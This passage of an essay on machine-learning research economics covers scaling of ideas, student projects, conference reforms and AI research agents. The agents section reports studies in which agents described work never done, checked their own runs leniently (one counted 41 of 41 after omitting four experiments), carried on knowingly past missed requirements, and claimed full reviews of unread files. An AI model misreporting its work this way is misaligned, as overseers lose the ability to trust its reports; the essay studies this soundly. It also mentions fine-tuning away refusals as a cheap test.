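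The main weakness of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is that it extrapolates far beyond the models they tested. Their largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI describes reaching modern scale from there as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTM. Their finding that the gap widened within the range they tested is much more reliable than the figure of 352.

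Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this kind of growth directly with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They changed how the models perform attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, was about half as efficient as the ordinary method in the smaller model and nearly as efficient in the larger one. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, went from 67% as efficient as the ordinary method in the smaller model to 93% in the larger one.

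Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the results contain an inconsistency. In the larger model, both methods finished with a lower error than the ordinary method. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, the methods' efficiency should therefore be at least 100%, but the reported figures are slightly lower.

### Large advances from small runs

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute can make important ideas hard to discover as well as hard to use. Critics reply that an idea can be far more useful at large scale and still be easy to spot in a small experiment.

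Sanderson and colleagues' best example is the Transformer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the models in the paper that introduced it took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. That is 28 hours on one H100, or about $110 at today's median price. The Transformer's advantage was already obvious at this scale, since Sanderson and colleagues report that the basic version matched the best earlier system for translating English into French with less than a twentieth of the compute.

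Multi-query attention also looked useful early on if researchers measured how fast a trained model produced answers. It is designed to improve that speed, so its effect on training efficiency is a poor measure of its value. Sanderson and colleagues note that in the original 2019 tests, on a small model, it cut the time to produce each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Researchers could also have calculated that the memory savings would matter more as models got bigger.

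Barnett looked at 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they calculate the same result more efficiently and so don't require full training runs.

These figures understate how much compute the discoveries took. Barnett counted only the experiments that successful papers reported, leaving out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas at scale. The Transformer is also an unusually large advance, and large effects are the easiest to see in small runs. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware got cheaper. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look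 good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Both sides could be right about different stages of research. Small experiments have been enough to find several of the most important ideas, but companies still need large ones to choose which of many promising ideas to put into an expensive model. An academic group can contribute a lot to finding ideas even if it can't afford the large experiments.

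### A rule for sorting ideas

Before asking for more compute, a researcher can sort an idea by what the cheapest convincing test would involve.

- **Cheap:** the researcher can measure the claimed effect in a small or downloaded model, and has a good reason to expect the same result in larger ones.
- **Partly testable:** the effect should appear in small models, but its size could change with scale. The researcher needs at least three model sizes, equally careful tuning for both methods and enough repeats to rule out luck.
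- **Expensive:** small models don't show the relevant behaviour at all, and nobody has released a larger model that would do instead.

| Idea | Cheapest useful test | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A faster way to calculate exactly the same result | Time a few training steps | Cheap |
| Whether fine-tuning on a few hundred examples stops a model refusing dangerous requests | Fine-tune an open model | Cheap |
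| A new optimiser | Compare it with AdamW at several sizes | Partly testable |
| A different reading order | Fit curves to about 90 small runs | Partly testable |
| Removing weapon-building instructions from pretraining text | Train two models that are large enough to give useful help | Expensive |

An expensive idea can become cheap to test if someone else trains and releases the models it requires. For example, if a company released two large models that differed only in whether their training data included weapon-building instructions, a student could compare them for a few dollars.

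For ideas in the middle category, it makes sense to increase the budget in steps. The $710 set of reading-order runs would stop at 10¹⁹ operations, while each of the large models needs about 59,000 times as much. A pair of seven-billion-parameter models would reduce that gap to a factor of 100. The pair would cost about $32,000 and use about 8,200 GPU-hours, which is within the limit of a British Gateway award. If the advantage of easy-first reading had shrunk steadily to nothing by that scale, a funder would have little reason to spend $3.2 million on the full test.

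## Small budgets for student projects

The $710 set of reading-order runs costs less than many laptops. If nobody runs it, that is probably because the adviser's three doctoral students are busy until the next deadline. One proposal is to match ideas like this with undergraduates, who need projects anyway. A researcher writes down ideas they won't get round to testing, and a team of students picks one as a course project or capstone. A small budget pays for the GPUs. The team reports what it found whether or not the idea worked, and somebody with more experience and money repeats the promising results properly.

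Courses, companies and individual researchers already do parts of this. The last step is the hardest for a course to provide, because the semester is over and the team has split up by the time a result looks promising.

### Lists of ideas for students

Some researchers publish ideas that they don't plan to pursue. In *A laundry list for AI research*, one of them invites undergraduates and software engineers to steal the ideas and send back results. One entry concerns the penalty that a language model learns to reduce during training. For each token, the usual penalty is

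−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. But people sometimes let a model try a problem k times and need only one good answer. The chance of picking the correct token at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the researcher tried a different penalty:

−log[1 − (1 − p)^k]

If p is 10% and k is 10, the chance of at least one correct pick is 65%, and the penalty drops from 2.3 to 0.43. Training then concentrates on tokens the model would probably miss even after ten tries. Models trained this way did better when given many attempts, but the gain was modest and the researcher moved on. A student who takes up the idea can start from that result, which might never have appeared in a paper.

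In another entry related to reading order, the researcher made extra training text by shuffling the sentences within each document, while keeping any order that seemed to affect the meaning. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of this text predicted new text better than one trained on the original documents repeated many times. It did poorly on benchmarks, and the reason is unclear. At November's median price, a run of this size costs about $330, so a team with $1,000 could train both models again and use the remaining money to investigate the benchmark scores.

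Some entries need almost no compute. For example, a team could write conversations in which a user tells a model that its correct answer is wrong, then count how often the model changes its answer.

*Open Research Seeds* is a similar list that avoids ideas requiring large models. Each entry has a first experiment, a list of risks and some reading. Students can announce which idea they have taken so that two teams don't duplicate work. Teachers also make lists, such as MIT OpenCourseWare's *project ideas* for a deep-learning course. It includes the question of why models that fill in hidden parts of a picture learn more useful features than models that copy the whole picture.

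A list of research ideas needs upkeep because a student who picks an outdated idea can waste a semester. In *Research Ideas*, which has entries from 2017, Gwern gives dates for some ideas and tries to mark those that later work has more or less completed. In an MIT guide to choosing course projects, a doctoral student recalls building a system that helped experts search long PDF reports. Less than a year later, ChatGPT could read PDFs.

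Publishing a list also carries a new risk, because anyone can now set an AI agent to work on a public idea and may finish before a team of undergraduates has working code. A researcher who wants students to have a fair chance may prefer to share the list only with their class.

These lists favour ideas that are cheap to test, so they do little for an idea whose decisive test costs $3.2 million.

### What a class can do in a semester

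The best-documented attempt to do machine-learning research with a whole class is a semester-long course at the University of Michigan. *Balancing Scaffolding and Autonomy*, by Chen, Jessica and colleagues, describes the course, which ran in autumn 2024 with more than 90 undergraduates and one faculty instructor. In this format, called course-based research, students do real research as part of a taught course instead of joining a laboratory as apprentices. The department has over 3,000 undergraduates, and places in its professors' laboratories are scarce.

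The instructor first tried the approach on 20 students over a summer. In the full course, students learned to read papers using a template. The instructor chose the first paper, and students later found their own. They practised replication on a shared paper. Each team then proposed a project, reproduced a published result and tried to extend it by changing or adding something. The course ended with a mock conference, at which teams submitted papers, reviewed one another's work, replied to their reviewers and presented posters.

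Starting from a published result helped beginners find a project. Students said that inventing one from nothing would have been much harder, but once they had worked closely with somebody else's code, they could see things to change. The changes were often small. One student recalled, "We just changed one part of the evaluation, but we had to defend why."

The approach also had problems. Some teams chose papers whose code was broken or undocumented, which delayed them or forced them to switch topics. Others had promising ideas for an extension but ran out of time. Students with less technical preparation weren't always sure what their model did.

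Chen and colleagues evaluated the course afterwards with six focus groups. The 26 students who took part said they had become more confident and understood research better. They had volunteered, so they may have been more enthusiastic than the rest of the class, and they were not compared with students who took an ordinary course. The researchers relied on the students' own accounts of what they had learned. They did not count how many extensions worked, check whether the replications were correct or ask whether other researchers used any of the results. The study is therefore decent evidence that one instructor can take 90 students through a research project, but it does not show how well the students tested new ideas.

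Other courses have taught through replication as well, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge gives students an audience for this work. Participants choose a published paper, try to reproduce its main claims and submit a report on what they found. A failed replication is easier to make interesting than a failed project on an untried idea, because it concerns a claim that other researchers may already believe. But readers will want to know whether the paper or the student was wrong, which can be hard to determine. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that used language models. None of the studies whose code ran was fully reproduced.

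Reproducing a whole paper also costs too much for most classes. The median full reproduction of an ICML paper in SAI's project cost about $8,900. For a smaller project, Calvin University suggests that students in a spring 2026 course pick a paper with one specific number, try to reproduce that number and then extend the work.

Time limits these projects more than the price of GPUs does. According to the MIT guide, a course project usually lasts four to six weeks. Its author sets aside $100 for computing in each course and has only once come close to spending $50. On the blog Randorithms, a machine-learning researcher who has mentored nearly a dozen undergraduates estimates that a new student may need two weeks to load a dataset or train a model, and at least a month to run a productive experiment. The researcher considers progress unlikely with less than ten hours of focused work a week.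 A six-week project therefore ends at about the time a beginner becomes productive, and doubling its GPU budget would change little. A two-semester capstone gives students time to learn the tools and then test something.

### Who pays for the GPUs

Universities already provide small amounts of computing for courses. NYU's *Project Instructions* for a spring 2026 course send most students to free online services and offer a few cloud credits to teams that need more. A few universities can provide far more. *Undergraduates on the Frontier of Intelligence Research* (Lang, 2026) reports that undergraduates at Harvard's Kempner Institute work on one of the largest academic clusters in the world.

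Companies also sponsor classes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, runs Tinker, a service for training open-weight language models. Its *Announcing Tinker Research and Teaching Grants* offers instructors $250 in credits for each student. Research grants start at $5,000. The first classes to receive credits included one at Stanford on models that imitate a person's writing style and one at Carnegie Mellon on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes students using the credits in their final projects for a language-processing course.

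Four students could pool their credits into a $1,000 budget and test whether fine-tuning stops an open model from refusing dangerous requests. They couldn't train the 90 small models for the reading-order experiment, because Tinker starts from pretrained models. Free credits steer students towards questions they can study with the sponsor's product, which is a mild restriction for a class on language models.

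Fellowships in AI safety come closest to the whole proposal, because they provide a mentor as well as a question. In SPAR, a part-time programme open to students, mentors describe projects and people apply to join one. MATS is full-time and more selective. These fellowships admit people individually, so they can give each person more attention than a student would get in a class of 90, but they reject many applicants.

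Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists project ideas and offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, which don't pay for anyone to supervise a student. One suggestion is to fine-tune a model on defensive cybersecurity skills, then measure how much better it gets at defence and at attack. Another is to find out which safety problems in heavily trained models researchers can predict from small training runs. If that worked, many other expensive safety questions would be cheaper to study.

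### A portfolio of 100 projects

Suppose a funder has 100 untested ideas, five of which are good. These numbers are invented. A student project on one idea costs $1,000. A proper test costs $20,000, enough to train about sixty one-billion-parameter models at November's median price. For simplicity, suppose also that a proper test always gives the right answer.

Students miss some good ideas and report that some bad ones work. Suppose they detect 40% of the good ideas and report positive results for 10% of the bad ones. The 100 projects then produce two correct positives and 9.5 false ones on average, and the funder pays for a proper test of all 11.5.

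| | Students first | Proper tests of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Student projects | $100,000 | – |
| Proper tests | 11.5, for $230,000 | 100, for $2 million |
| Good ideas confirmed | 2 | 5 |
| Cost per confirmed idea | $165,000 | $400,000 |

The student scheme confirms fewer good ideas but costs much less for each. With the same $330,000, the funder could properly test 16 or 17 ideas picked at random and would find 0.8 good ones on average, compared with two under the student scheme.

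If s is the share of good ideas that students detect, the cost per confirmed idea is

$58,000 / s + $20,000

This rises above $400,000 when s falls below about 15%, and the scheme is then worse than testing every idea properly. That threshold is surprisingly low, since students who reported positive results at random 10% of the time would detect 10% of the good ideas. They need to do only slightly better than this because a proper test costs 20 times as much as a student project.

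The cost per confirmed idea also depends on the other assumptions.

| Good ideas on the list | Students detect | False alarms | Students first | Proper tests of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 10% | $92,500 | $400,000 |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | $260,000 | $400,000 |
| 5 | 40% | 35% | $402,500 | $400,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | $765,000 | $2 million |

Each false alarm leads the funder to spend $20,000 on a bad idea. A team that tunes its new method carefully but leaves the baseline at default settings will often report a gain that isn't real, as happened in professional comparisons with AdamW. Giving every team a well-tuned baseline program could therefore save the funder more money than giving them extra GPUs.

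An idea confirmed in this way has worked in models of about a billion parameters, but it might still fail in larger ones. If such an idea is worth less than its $165,000 cost, the funder shouldn't choose either plan.

### The supervisor's time

The calculation leaves out the supervisors' time. The Randorithms mentor holds an hour-long orientation meeting, an hour-long meeting to choose a project, and weekly meetings after that. If the weekly meetings last an hour and continue for 14 weeks, the total is 16 hours, or two working days. The same mentor estimates that an experienced researcher can often reach a conclusion in two days that would take a newcomer two months. So supervising a student may not save a researcher any time.

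If the supervisor's time is worth $100 an hour, each student project costs $2,600 instead of $1,000. The cost per confirmed idea rises to $245,000, and students must detect about 24% of the good ideas for the scheme to break even. Supervising 100 projects would also take 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work.

A class spreads this cost over many teams. The Michigan instructor met each team for about 20 minutes at a time. If these meetings took place every two weeks for 14 weeks, each team would use less than two and a half hours of the instructor's time, and the cost per confirmed idea would be about $177,000. Teams got some of the remaining help they needed from teaching assistants, templates and other students' feedback. But some students found the meetings too short, and an instructor with over 20 teams can't know every topic well. Short meetings probably also lower the detection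 rate, because mistakes such as a learning rate set ten times too high can go unnoticed.

An expert's time may be best spent before the project starts. The Randorithms mentor says that less than 5% of their own workable ideas become successful projects, but about half of their projects with undergraduates have had good results. The undergraduate projects do better because the mentor screens the ideas first. Before offering an idea to a student, the mentor spends an hour looking for earlier work that would rule it out, and tries it on a toy problem or calculates whether the hoped-for result is possible.

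One mentor's estimates are weak evidence, and "successful" may mean something more modest for an undergraduate project, but the estimates suggest that a good list of ideas takes a lot of work to produce. If two days of screening per idea could cut the 100 ideas to ten without losing any of the five good ones, the screening would cost $160,000 and proper tests of the ten would cost $200,000. Each confirmed idea would then cost $72,000, without any student projects. Real screening would surely lose some good ideas, especially strange ones. The main objection is that the screening would take 200 days, which is more than anyone with a list of untested ideas has to spare.

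### What a failed project shows

Three of the five good ideas in the portfolio look bad when students test them. Students get negative results for 88.5 ideas, of which 3.4% are good. Before testing, an idea had a 5% chance of being good, so a student's negative result hardly changes the odds.

Publishing every result could do harm. If a student reports that reading order makes no difference after training only one pair of small models with a poor learning rate, other researchers may drop the idea. A useful report would list the reading order, model size and settings tested, the number of times the team repeated the comparison, and the smallest effect it could have detected. Researchers could then tell that the idea is still untested on larger models or with better settings. Including these details takes a few pages and no extra GPU-hours.

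Students can also show that their experiment could have detected a real improvement. A team testing a new optimiser could first check that its program reproduces the known advantage of Muon over AdamW in small models. If it doesn't, the team has a bug or too few repeats, and finding no advantage for the new optimiser means little. The Michigan course builds in this check by having teams reproduce a published result before they change anything.

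A funder could measure the detection rate of a whole class the same way. Among the 100 ideas, it could include ten that experts have already tested thoroughly but that students are unlikely to know. If five of the ten truly work and the students detect only one of them, the funder has good reason to doubt the negative results for the other 90. Ten projects are too few for a precise estimate, but they would give a better one than the 40% guessed in the example.

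### Students need papers too

Doctoral students avoid risky ideas partly because they need publications, and many undergraduates need them too. The Randorithms mentor asks new students about their plans and puts those who will apply to doctoral programmes within six months on an existing project, because a new idea is less likely to lead to a paper in time. Even a validated idea typically takes six months to become a draft and another six to get through submission and revisions. At least one student took the Michigan course to become a stronger doctoral applicant, and a project that ends with "no difference" may not help much.

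One advantage of courses over laboratories is that an instructor can give full marks for a negative result, and a student who is sure of a good grade has much less reason to hide a failure. The MIT guide says that the only return from a course project is a grade, and that several MIT courses reward students for explaining why a method failed. Its author got a satisfactory grade for a computational biology project that never fully worked. The team had shown which parts behaved as expected and why the others needed more time or different data.

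The proposal can weaken this advantage. If a promising result leads to a $20,000 follow-up and perhaps a place on the resulting paper, students have a reason to make their results look promising. An instructor can reduce the temptation by grading the plan before the experiment and the quality of the work after it. The instructor can also promise credit on any later paper to teams whose careful tests ruled ideas out.

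A grade also attracts a different mix of students than a research job does. Those most likely to run an excellent test may already be working in a professor's laboratory, where they can become co-authors. The students left for the course could still be very good, because a department like Michigan's has far more capable undergraduates than laboratory places. But many will have internships, jobs and four other courses, and no plans to do research again.

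### Research agents as testers

Students may no longer be the cheapest way to run experiments, because researchers can now give many experiments to an AI system. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, describes giving some experiments to a small Google model in March. The model wrote the programs, fixed the errors and started the runs in 15 minutes for less than a dollar, which would have taken Raffel or a student a day or two. Raffel suggests that agents could let researchers with enough compute explore more ideas in parallel and stop publishing the mediocre ones.

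A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. Agents do best when a program can score the result. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tests hundreds of ideas from language models at once. On a pretraining task, the system turned over 90% of the ideas from two 2025 Claude models into working experiments. Many project ideas on public lists for students are similar to this task, in that they change how a small model is trained and try to reduce a metric.

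*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that when an agent fails to carry out a promising idea, the failure looks like evidence against the idea. The same happens when a student's project fails because of bugs.

Agents have more trouble with open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agents' papers.

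The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also proposed hypotheses much like the ones the human researchers started with. But they rejected their best hypotheses after small tests on weak data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The human researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, though they found a few minor results interesting. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

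Two questions are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But these agents had a low detection rate because they gave up on good ideas after weak tests, and that mistake makes a student portfolio expensive.

A larger experiment is closer to the student proposal, because human scientists supplied the ideas. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, for a total of 15 untested ways to follow up their own papers. The topics ranged from plasma physics to machine learning for science. Each scientist also set out what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents then each attempted every project with no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 resulting papers, including those from the agent that ran on it.

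None of the papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy, often because the paper didn't match the code or because it described work the agent had never done. The agents differed a great deal.

| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Share of the scientists' other requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
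| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44% |

The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than their predecessors, so anyone relying on older results will probably underestimate agents. The standard was also very strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single requirement. 128 papers lacked adequate supporting files, such as a dated plan written before the final tests, and many student projects would also fail for lack of such files. Lee and colleagues did not give the tasks to students, so their results don't show whether students or agents would do better.

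The typical failure was careless checking. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then used that program's list to check whether everything had finished, and the result was 41 out of 41. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway.

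In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from these papers by hand. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five used numbers that did appear in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent might report an error rate for the easy-first model that came from a run with different settings. Searching the files for the reported number won't catch this kind of mistake, so the reader has to find out which run produced the number.

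Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers. It passed twice as many as the original grader had, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the choice of grader.

Other tests confirm that agents' reports of their own work are unreliable. In the file-review tasks in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 68% of runs. Most of their reports on those runs either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results had passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results once the system required proof before accepting a claim.

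Such errors are easier to fix in an agent's work than in a student's, because the agent records everything it runs. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists direct a research agent and use separate audit agents to examine its records. The audits helped them catch errors and stop test data from leaking into training. Audits could also make the student portfolio cheaper. Suppose a $1,000 audit of each positive result removed half the false alarms and none of the good ideas. The funder would pay for about seven proper tests instead of 11.5, and the cost per confirmed idea would fall from $165,000 to about $123,000.

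For a well-defined idea with a clear score, an AI agent is probably already a better tester than a team of beginners. It can start immediately, and the researcher can rerun it the next day if it misreads the instructions. This weakens the case for using student projects to clear a backlog of ideas. The $1,000 would still be useful for GPUs, but the researcher could spend it without a class. In *ResearchGym* (2026), one agent run beat the human solution from a highly rated ICML 2025 paper, but agents reached that level only occasionally.

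Someone still has to check which runs are reliable, and researchers are no less busy than before. Students could do much of this checking and would learn a good deal about experiments from it. In the reading-order project, an agent could write the code and start all 90 runs in an afternoon. A team of four students could then spend the semester confirming that each run used the text and settings stated in the report, retraining a few of the models themselves, and looking for a bug that would explain the result.

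## Changes to review, hiring and grants

A team of students could spend a semester checking 90 training runs, find that reading order makes no difference, and have little chance of publishing the result at a main conference. Conferences, universities and funders have tried or proposed many changes to what they reward. Some would make such a result easier to publish or a risky project safer to start. Others would only reduce the number of papers reviewers have to read.

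### Labels for unusual papers

For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to label each paper with one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five, but NeurIPS (2026) tells them to interpret the criteria differently for each type. A theory paper, for example, doesn't need experiments.

The Concept & Feasibility category is for highly original ideas that are too big to validate in one paper. NeurIPS (2026) gives two older papers as examples. One introduced capsule networks, an image-recognition design that its inventors had tested mainly on small pictures of handwritten digits. The design attracted much interest but never became a standard tool. The other introduced a way to fit statistical models to very large datasets, and many researchers went on to use it. A category for risky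 ideas should produce some papers whose methods become widely used and some whose methods don't.

The type for negative results covers only results that contradict something many researchers believe, and authors have to explain them through careful analysis. In a 2016 example, researchers trained image-recognition networks on data with random labels. The networks memorised the labels, which undermined the usual explanations of why networks do well on new images. The students' finding about reading order would probably not qualify, because it would surprise few people.

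Authors can't change a paper's type after submission, so choosing a demanding one is risky. Someone whose experiments are simply too small might choose Concept & Feasibility and hope for sympathetic reviewers, but the high bar for originality makes this unlikely to work. The official descriptions of this type also differ. The NeurIPS handbook describes it as high-risk work "with preliminary results", while under the reviewers' guidelines it needs strong support, and partly supported ideas belong in workshops.

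The handbook also asks area chairs to encourage risk, and says that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first. This is sensible advice, but area chairs lose nothing by continuing to prefer safe papers. By early December, NeurIPS did not appear to have published acceptance rates by type, so we can't yet tell whether the labels changed any decisions.

### Tracks for refutations and replications

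In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences should publish papers that correct earlier ones. Conferences have no permanent editors who could attach a correction to a flawed paper, so criticism often ends up on social media. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter, saying that the field would not value a paper about it.

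Reviewers in the proposed track would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it concerns a central claim, and how influential the criticised work is. The original authors could respond. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that main tracks already accept some critiques and have given one an award, but they argue that reviewers are often indifferent to the earlier paper or connected to the people who wrote it.

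A refutation can also be wrong. One team later found errors in the experiments behind its own critique and had to revise its claims. Judging critiques by the fame of their targets would encourage people to attack well-known papers, and an AI agent can now produce a plausible attack in a few hours. SAI's attempts to reproduce ICML papers showed that a failed reproduction is weak evidence that the original authors made a mistake.

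NeurIPS adopted a milder version this year by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track. The challenge began at ICLR in 2018. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the organisers say that failing to reproduce a result is as valuable as confirming it. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires authors to get the paper into the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) first. The paper is also left out of the conference's proceedings, so a student can present a replication at NeurIPS but can't list it as a NeurIPS paper.

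### Reviewing the plan before the result

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and the experimental plan before the authors have results. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper even if the results are negative, as long as the authors follow the plan.

Psychologists have used registered reports for years. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ordinary publishing hides many failures.

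Machine-learning venues have barely tried registered reports. Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed plans before results, but the main conferences did not adopt the format. Researchers could cheat by running an experiment first and then submitting a "plan" for it. That would be easy with the 90 small reading-order runs and much harder with the full-size test. Expensive experiments also gain the most from early review, since a reviewer can ask for another baseline before anyone has spent the money. The format suits exploratory research less well, because a researcher may need to change direction partway through.

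### Journals first, conferences afterwards

In a 2020 blog post, *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio worried that conference deadlines push researchers to submit work before checking it properly. He suggested that researchers submit papers to a fast-turnaround journal whenever the work is ready, and that conferences choose their programmes from the papers the journal has accepted.

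TMLR began taking submissions two years later, according to TMLR (2026), and works much like the journal Bengio described. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* tells editors to accept a paper, even one of modest significance, if the evidence supports its claims and at least some readers would be interested. A careful report that reading order makes no difference could meet both conditions. Resubmitting without improvement is also harder than at a conference, because authors must link to the rejected version and describe what they changed.

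The second half of Bengio's plan exists only on a small scale. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML accept some journal papers for presentation without another review. NeurIPS lists a 2026 limit of 150 such papers each for ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS took 88, including 64 from TMLR by its own count. The three conferences together therefore have at most 388 such places, compared with about 17,000 papers accepted to their latest main tracks with published counts.

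A TMLR paper also needs a special certificate to be eligible for conference presentation, and the editors give the usual certificate only to work they consider suitable for a conference. This restores the judgement of significance that TMLR had removed. A modest negative result can therefore get into the journal but probably not into the conference, where it would do more for a student's career.

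### Choosing papers in hindsight

Raffel proposes a conference that takes no submissions. Its committee would invite researchers who had published something influential in the past year or so, and they could talk about their current work. Reviewers would not have to guess which new papers will matter, which the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers did poorly. Nobody has tried the full proposal, though Raffel vaguely remembers a similar format at NeurIPS in 2015.

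A committee that relies on nominations may favour well-connected people, as happened in Rubin and Schneider's simulation of scientific credit. Authors might also put more effort into publicity. After a year, the committee can see whether a paper is popular but often can't tell whether an unusual idea works. Students who need a job soon also can't wait for an invitation, so the format would help readers find good work more than it would help researchers take risks.

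### Paying and punishing reviewers

Better reviewing could make all these decisions less random. *Want Better ML Reviews? Stop Asking Nicely and Start Incentivizing with a Credit System* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a currency called OpenReview Points that reviewers could use at any participating conference.

| Earning points | Spending points |
|---|---|
| Standard review: 1 | Skip an assigned review duty: 5 |
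| Emergency review: 2 | Excuse a co-author from reviewing: 10 |
| Outstanding reviewer: 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer: 50 |
| Expert review that an author requested: 50 | Free conference registration: 100 |

To improve reviewing, conferences have so far relied mostly on punishment. In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that would otherwise have been accepted, because their authors included highly irresponsible reviewers. At NeurIPS, late reviewers can't see the reviews of their own papers until they finish, and grossly negligent reviewers may have their own papers rejected. Zhong argues that such penalties are too harsh for the more common problem of lazy, formulaic reviews. Small rewards and deductions could be used more widely.

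No conference has tested the points system. With these point values, a reviewer could earn a free registration with either 100 ordinary reviews or two requested ones, so people would have a strong reason to arrange requests with friends. Points for each completed review would also reward speed unless somebody judged the quality, the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. If points produced more careful reviews, Liu and colleagues' model suggests that even a temporary scheme might have a lasting effect.

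### Caps on papers

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' work is to limit how much people can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes arXiv's cap of two papers a month as a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to a record 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Papers that arXiv rejects count towards the cap, but theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that papers uploaded by a co-author do not. telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns. It is too early to tell whether the cap will slow the growth in submissions.

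Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteer moderators have. Someone who uses AI to get from question to answer in days may have more than two good papers a month. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), from ACL Rolling Review, a shared review system for language-processing conferences, similarly says that the system receives more good-faith papers than it can handle. A cap can't distinguish these papers from careless ones.

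TMLR gives each author a yearly quota, and a paper with more authors uses less of each author's quota. The published settings seem to allow two papers a year for someone who always writes alone, or nine for someone who always has eight co-authors. Reviewers and editors get twice the quota.

On that reading, a solo paper uses half of its author's budget, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of each person's. A researcher could therefore submit more papers by adding co-authors with unused budget. TMLR's rules require every author to make a substantial contribution, but an editor can't easily check this.

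A simpler cap would instead give authors a reason to remove names from papers. Zhong cites figures for ICLR 2025 in which one person appeared on 42 submissions, while nobody was first author on more than seven. Zhong suspects, without direct evidence, that people with so many submissions would take their names off some papers and their teams would still submit those papers.

Submission caps do little to change which questions students choose. The hypothetical student who submits each of six small projects twice would make 12 conference submissions in two years, so a limit of two a month would never affect them. A much stricter limit might persuade people to save their submissions for their best work, but it would not reduce the risk that an ambitious project fails.

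### Judging candidates by a few papers

A hiring committee could remove much of the reward for volume by reading two or three papers chosen by each candidate and ignoring the rest. In 2015 the Computing Research Association recommended that departments concentrate on a few important publications. Few, if any, computer science departments seem to have measured the effect.

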